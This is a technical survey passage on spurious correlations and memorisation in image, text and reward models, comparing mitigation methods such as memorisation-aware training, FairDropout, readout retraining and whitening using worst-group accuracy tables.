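CLIP models learn to match images with captions. They can then classify a photograph by comparing it with the name of each class, without training a readout on labelled examples. Any shortcut they use when they classify this way must come from pretraining, so memorised exceptions in a small labelled dataset cannot explain it.

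*Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tested 18 CLIP variants, gives an example of such a shortcut, in which CLIP labelled a photograph "water ouzel", a river bird, because of the surrounding water. It also criticises an earlier benchmark of animals on unusual backgrounds for sorting its images into easy and hard sets by CLIP's own accuracy. This guarantees some difference in accuracy between the sets, so the size of the difference is a poor measure of reliance on the background.

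*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers, and that larger CLIP variants did better than smaller ones. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous class names such as "crane" and with text printed in the image. Training a readout on labelled images may add shortcuts of its own, which would explain CLIP's advantage over linear classifiers. But CLIP's broader training data could also explain it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the readout.

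Studies using Waterbirds come closer to testing the mechanism, although their image networks are smaller and were pretrained on labelled photographs. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a residual network and looked for directions in its final representation that responded to the background. Suppressing these directions raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points without changing the network's weights. The representation therefore contained enough information about the bird to classify it more accurately, but the readout had given the background too much weight.

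The group accuracies that You and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how much memorisation contributed in their network:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% | 0.4 |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% | 12.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% | 12.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% | 1.4 |

The larger gaps in the minority groups are consistent with memorisation. But the network misclassified 64% of new landbirds on water and 52% of those in its training set, so memorisation can explain at most about 12 points of the error on new images. For the rest, the network used the background without fitting the exceptions. The minimum-norm account does not cover this case, because it applies only to networks that fit their training data exactly.

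When You et al. fine-tuned the network to depend less on a few critical channels, worst-group accuracy rose by 16.9 points. Their method also gave more influence to examples that the network found difficult, so the gain is weaker evidence for memorisation than it seems. *FairDropout* (2025) tested memorisation more directly on CelebA by switching off the neurons that mattered most for individual training photographs of blond men. In about 75% of cases, worst-group accuracy on test images improved. If those neurons had only stored isolated examples, switching them off should have made little difference to new images, so they probably also carried features that other photographs share.

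### Misleading cues in text

Some language experiments remove every counterexample, which rules out memorised exceptions as the cause. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative review did. A model trained on about 4,000 of these reviews learned to treat a mention of ambiance as a sign of a positive review. This setup is the cue-conflict condition from Dasgupta and colleagues' experiments.

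*UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers for shortcuts on their training data. It selects counterexamples, which contain a cue but have the opposite label to the one the cue suggests, and checks whether the classifier predicts the cue's label more often on them than on examples without the cue. Only cues that pass this screen are tested again with edited texts. A classifier that had memorised its counterexamples would label them correctly, so the screen would reject the cue even if it still misled the classifier on new texts. Running the same comparison on held-out counterexamples would avoid this problem.

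In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) changed the cue in a text and averaged a language model's predictions over the edited versions. The averaged predictions were nearly as good as those of models fine-tuned on data without the correlation. The original models must therefore have learned much of what they needed to answer correctly, but the cue distorted how they used it. A minimum-norm solution and a model trained on noisy core features would both behave this way, so the result does not distinguish between them.

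### Length and style in reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's responses. It usually starts as a pretrained language model and learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. If r is the score, the standard loss on a pair is

log(1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

This is the logistic loss with the difference in scores as the margin. So if we train only the readout and it can fit every preference, gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier for the differences between the two responses' representations. The earlier results on shared and memorised features then apply to pairs of responses.

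Response length is the best-known shortcut here. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that choosing the longer response matches 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, two collections of human judgements. These correlations are far weaker than the 95% in Waterbirds. The Chatbot Arena figure corresponds to ρ = 0.14 in the earlier ridge formula. With no penalty and a core noise variance of 1, the weight on length would be about 0.14 times the weight on quality. The weights would be equal only at a noise variance of about 7. A strong length bias therefore suggests that quality is very hard to read from the representation, or that length is unusually easy to use.

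Longer answers can also be better, so length is not a purely spurious feature. *One Bias After Another* (2026) controls for this with maths questions, whose answers can be short or long and equally correct. An older reward model based on DeBERTa gave higher scores to wordy answers, but state-of-the-art models in 2026 could overcorrect and penalise them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer maths answers. But it compares answers to different questions, and harder questions may need longer answers. The first paper's design is better because it holds correctness fixed.

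A preference for small weights alone does not easily explain the change of direction, because it would favour length only in the direction that fits the training preferences. The change more likely comes from developers' attempts to remove the older bias, and *One Bias After Another* notes that such attempts often overcorrect.

Reward models also respond to several other cues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers, as well as length and word overlap. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds agreement with the user's opinions and the position of an answer, and argues that correcting one bias can shift reliance to another. The minimum-norm solution would also spread weight over several correlated cues and put more on the rest when one becomes unavailable. But doing this would help any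 model predict noisy human judgements, because each cue carries some information about what people prefer.

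## Ways to reduce reliance on the shortcut

The minimum-norm solution relies on a shortcut when using it and memorising its exceptions requires smaller weights than using the core feature alone. Methods can change that comparison by adding or removing training examples, making memorisation less useful, or refitting the readout. Many of these methods need labels showing which examples belong to minority groups, either for training or for choosing settings, so part of their success may depend on those labels.

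### Adding the missing combination

In the partial exposure task, the training set contains a green diamond, a purple diamond and a purple circle, but no green circle. The table shows the effect of adding a fourth example at a salience of 0.4. When the green circle is in the training set, its margin is 1 by construction, so the table reports only the part of its output that comes from "green" and "circle", the features it shares with other objects.

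| Fourth training example | From "green" | From "circle" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a second purple diamond | 0.635 | −0.165 | 0.471 |
| Purple square ("fep") | 0.617 | −0.131 | 0.486 |
| Green square ("dax") | 0.727 | −0.182 | 0.545 |
| Green circle ("dax") | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Adding the green square strengthens the colour rule, because two daxes now share the weight on "green", but it slightly increases the weight on "circle". Only adding the green circle removes the shortcut, because each shape then occurs once with each name and shape no longer helps fit the examples. The remaining shortfall of 0.2 is the memorisation leak. The two names are also equally common, so an intercept can no longer reverse the answer as it did at low salience.

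### Choosing which examples to keep

New photographs of a rare combination may be hard to get, and a developer may not know which combination is missing. Developers can instead change the proportions by discarding data. Subsampling uses group labels to choose what to discard. Coreset selection looks for a small subset that can stand in for the full training set, usually by scoring how difficult each example is.

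Dharmasiri and colleagues tested five such scores on ten datasets with known spurious correlations. One, EL2N, is the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct label. Examples that contradict the shortcut tend to score high, so keeping the highest-scoring examples should weaken the correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the data. The results in the last column rely on group labels.

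| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Random, balanced by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

Keeping the hardest examples beat random selection on six of the ten datasets, tied on one and did worse on three. On CelebA, keeping the easiest examples worked best, the opposite of the result on Waterbirds.

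Selecting the hardest examples also failed when the subset was very small, even though it gave the weakest correlation of any rule. To find out why, the researchers fixed the number of examples from each group and varied only their difficulty. The hardest examples in each group gave worst-group accuracy no better than randomly chosen ones, and sometimes lower, probably because many of them are mislabelled or barely recognisable. A model can fit a waterbird hidden behind reeds only by memorising it, so the photograph does little to shift weight from the background to the bird. Leaving out the hardest 3% helped in several cases where the original rule had failed badly.

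### Memorisation-aware training

Another approach keeps all the data but changes how much fitting it reduces the loss. Bayat and colleagues base their version on a theorem about a linear classifier with a weight penalty that approaches zero. The theorem derives both outcomes of their simulation, with and without example-specific noise.

The theorem's stated conditions seem too weak to guarantee the failure with noise. They require the number of noise features to be much larger than the logarithm of the number of examples, which makes any two noise vectors nearly orthogonal. But if the minority examples far outnumber the noise features, the classifier cannot use the noise to memorise them all and has to use the core feature. The similar theorem by Puli and colleagues requires many more noise features than minority examples.

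Memorisation-aware training (MAT) uses predictions on held-out examples, which memorisation cannot improve:

1. Train two networks on random halves of the training set, with a procedure that encourages both to rely on the shortcut.
2. For each example, take the prediction of the network that did not train on it.
3. Convert these predictions into calibrated probabilities, using a table of how often each prediction goes with each true label.
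4. Train a new network, adding the logarithms of these probabilities to its outputs when computing the loss. Leave them out at test time.

Suppose the held-out networks rely on the background, and the calibrated probability of "waterbird" is 95% over water and 5% over land. The shift then adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to the margin for a waterbird on water and subtracts 2.94 from the margin for a waterbird on land. The shift already includes all the information about the label that the background contains, so the new network can reduce its loss further only by learning about the bird or by memorising.

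Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting the outputs is more robust than reweighting because it changes the solution that training approaches. They show this in a small simulation where the shift grows in proportion to the size of the weights. In MAT, however, the shift is fixed, which at large margins is equivalent to reweighting, so its effect on a separable dataset also fades with long training. MAT therefore still depends on early stopping, and its procedure stops training when worst-group accuracy on a validation set no longer improves.

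The researchers tested MAT on pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. No method in the table used group labels for training or validation. The last column shows results for a method that infers groups from the mistakes of the same kind of held-out networks, then trains with group DRO, which gives more weight to the group with the highest loss.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | MAT | Inferred groups and group DRO |
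|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.0% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 68.1% | 72.2% |

The last two columns are close on three of the four datasets, so most of the gain probably comes from the held-out predictions rather than from the way MAT uses them. On CivilComments, MAT barely improved on ordinary training. It reached 74.0% with true group labels in the validation set, so the choice of settings and stopping point mattered more there than the method.

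On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues also estimated memorisation scores for the training photographs. After ordinary training, the scores were higher for the minority groups. After MAT, they were lower overall and similar across groups. One would expect this if the network had memorised less, but a network that had simply learned to recognise the birds better would show the same pattern.

### Confining memorisation to some of the units

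*FairDropout* (the paper and its method share a name) lets the network memorise but tries to keep the results in units that it can later switch off:

1. Choose a layer and reserve a share of its units, for instance 20%, for all examples.
2. Assign each training example a random subset of the remaining units, and switch off the others whenever that example appears.
3. At test time, switch off all the units outside the shared part.

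On CelebA, the same trained network had a worst-group accuracy of around 45% with the memorising units on and around 80% with them off.

As in the paper's earlier test with individual neurons, the improvement suggests that the memorising units stored more than isolated examples. Each was active for about one training image in five, so it could also encode the pattern that men are rarely blond. Switching these units off may have removed part of the shortcut.

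In a wider benchmark, the method improved worst-group accuracy on all five datasets, by between 2 points on chest X-rays and 18 on CelebA. The CelebA figure is corrected because the published table probably swaps the ordinary-training results for CelebA and Waterbirds. The table gives 69.1% for CelebA and 57.6% for Waterbirds, but *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.1% for Waterbirds from the same benchmark.

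FairDropout needs no group labels. The researchers chose its settings by worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels. But the results depend heavily on those settings. With each example assigned 10% of the memorising units, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 71.7% when 20% of the units were shared to 56.1% when half were shared. The best layer for FairDropout also varied between datasets.

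### Retraining the readout

If the representation already contains the core feature, as it did in several of the earlier experiments, it may be enough to replace the readout. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed this in 2023 under the name deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the readout, and discard the readout.
3. Take held-out data with the same number of examples from each group.
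4. Fit a new readout to these data.

Balancing the groups changes which rule needs the smaller weights. In the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues, half the examples in a balanced dataset are exceptions to the background rule. The memorisation term in that rule's squared norm is therefore proportional to 2n, compared with 0.46n for a rule that uses a noisy view of the bird.

Later work found that retraining the readout sometimes helped even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the cause was neural collapse, in which the representations of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point. The representations of held-out images would not have collapsed, so gradient descent could find a better max-margin readout for them.

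Their experiments on four standard datasets did not support this idea. Collapse did not seem to occur within the usual training time. The new readout approached the max-margin solution extremely slowly, as convergence results for logistic loss suggest. Its smallest training margin also predicted group accuracy poorly.

The evidence supported group balance as the explanation for why retraining helps. Retraining improved greatly on ordinary training when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, but gave no improvement when the balance was the same. Two methods that appeared to work without group labels in fact balance the groups indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the original network gave to the correct label. With γ = 5, an example with p = 0.05 counts about 110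 times as much as one with p = 0.99, and most examples with a low p are in the minority groups.

The *FairDropout* benchmark covers the case where developers can balance only the classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the two entries for ordinary training moved to what are probably their correct positions.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | FairDropout | Readout retrained on balanced classes | Both |
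|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 77.8% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 75.6% | 73.7% | 77.6% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.1% | 85.9% | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 70.3% | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 70.6% | 67.1% | 70.3% |

Retraining lowered worst-group accuracy slightly on three datasets and helped most on Waterbirds. Waterbirds is a favourable case because its standard validation set lacks the strong correlation of its training set, so balancing the classes in the validation set nearly balances the groups.

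Retraining the readout cannot add a core feature that the network never learned, so Park and colleagues modify the representation during training. They estimate one direction from the differences between backgrounds within a class, and another from the differences between classes on the same background. They then penalise the readout for aligning with the first direction and reward it for aligning with the second. This method reached 91.2% on Waterbirds, but it requires a group label for every training image.

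### Changing what counts as small weights

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, remove the advantage of strong features by rescaling the representation. They first write the squared norm in terms of the directions along which the representation varies:

|w|² = v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …

Here λₖ is the variance of the representation along direction k, and vₖ measures how much the output depends on that direction. Whitening rescales all directions to a variance of 1 before the readout is fitted. It requires no group labels or knowledge that a shortcut exists. Like margin control, it also discourages margins larger than necessary.

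The paper's theorem covers the whitened max-margin readout when there are more noise features than examples. For example, suppose a spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of cases and is five times as large as the core feature, with little noise in either (a standard deviation of 0.1 before scaling). After whitening, the core feature contributes 0.97 to the output for a typical majority example and the spurious feature contributes 0.02, whatever the spurious feature's scale. Without whitening, the contributions are about 0.48 and 0.41 if there are 1,000 examples, the noise vectors have a squared length of 400 (as in the paper's simulation), and there are enough noise features to make these vectors nearly orthogonal.

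Whitening helps less when the core feature is noisy. With a standard deviation of 1 for both features, the formula gives contributions of 0.40 and 0.24. Their ratio is what least squares would find with unlimited data, so whitening removes the advantage of scale, but the background still helps predict the noisy training data. In simulations with 1,000 examples, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples, and much higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training when there were more. Whitening can also magnify directions that barely vary and carry no information, so Holstege and colleagues adjust the variance estimates to limit this.

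### Finding the minority without group labels

Several methods try to identify the minority examples by their behaviour in training. Just Train Twice, an older method, trains a network briefly, marks the examples it gets wrong and gives them more weight in a second run. It is difficult to decide when to stop the first run. Bayat and colleagues cite a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% for the method on CelebA, with settings chosen using group labels. In the benchmark that *FairDropout* uses, where no group labels were available, it scored 48.3%, below ordinary training.

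Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, score the difficulty of the core and spurious features separately:

1. Train a first network for a tenth of the usual time, and after each pass give more weight to the examples it already fits well. This strengthens its reliance on the shortcut.
2. Train a second network with the logarithm of the first one's probabilities added to its output, as in MAT, so that it has to learn the core feature.
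3. Average each example's loss over training in both networks. Such an average is a cheap substitute for Feldman's memorisation score.
4. Keep the examples with a high loss in the first network, which are probably the minority, up to the chosen size of the subset.
5. Fill any remaining places with other examples. For small subsets, choose them from all levels of difficulty in the second network; for large ones, take the easiest.
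6. Train an ordinary network on the result.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy with 10% of the training data. Both baselines use the same architecture for each dataset. The last column gives results for random selection that uses true group labels to favour the minority.

| Dataset | All data, balanced classes | Selected 10% | Random 10% with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
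| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% | 70.1% |
| UrbanCars-B (cars on city or country backgrounds) | 66.0% | 84.3% | 84.0% |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The right subset size also depends on the number of minority examples, which the user is assumed not to know. Ten per cent of Waterbirds is about 480 photographs, enough for all 240 minority photographs and an equal number of others. At 40%, the minority can make up at most an eighth of the subset, and worst-group accuracy was 88.6%. Fazla and Hashemi took their training settings from earlier studies instead of tuning them, so if those studies used group labels to choose the settings, these results indirectly depend on group labels too.

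Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for the minority after training has finished, when the loss is close to zero on every example:

1. Train a network until it fits the training set.
2. Blur every training image, and flag those whose predicted class changes.
3. Divide each class into flagged and unflagged images.
4. Retrain from the original pretrained weights, drawing equally often from each of the four resulting sets.

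A memorised answer depends on details of one image, so it should be more fragile than an answer that follows a shared rule. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the minority images, but only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images belonged to the minority, because the majority is so much larger.

| ResNet-50 on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Overall test accuracy |
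|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.3% | 85.8% |
| Rebalanced with flagged images | 80.8% | 88.9% |
| Rebalanced with true group labels | 85.8% | 92.3% |

Despite the false positives, minority images made up about 22% of the second network's training data, compared with 5% in the original data and 50% with true group labels. This may explain why such imprecise detection brought most of the benefit.

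The result is weaker evidence for memorisation than it appears. Blurring removes the fine details of a bird but leaves the colours of water and forest. A network that had learned both features would then rely on the background, so its answer would change mainly on minority images even if it had memorised none of them. Kumar reports that the signal seemed weaker earlier in training, but this is expected under both explanations, because a network that still misclassifies a minority image by its background is already wrong before the image is blurred. The method might also fail when the shortcut is a fine detail, such as the metal token on an X-ray. The experiment covers one dataset, one training run and one blur size.

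These methods are hard to rank because their reported starting accuracies differ widely, even on Waterbirds with a pretrained ResNet-50. Before any correction, worst-group accuracy was 57.3% in Kumar's experiment, 66.4% in the label-free comparison by Bayat and colleagues, and 81.2% in that of Fazla and Hashemi, who balanced the classes and used a strong weight penalty. The 24-point gap between the lowest and highest starting accuracies is about as large as the gain Kumar obtained from rebalancing.
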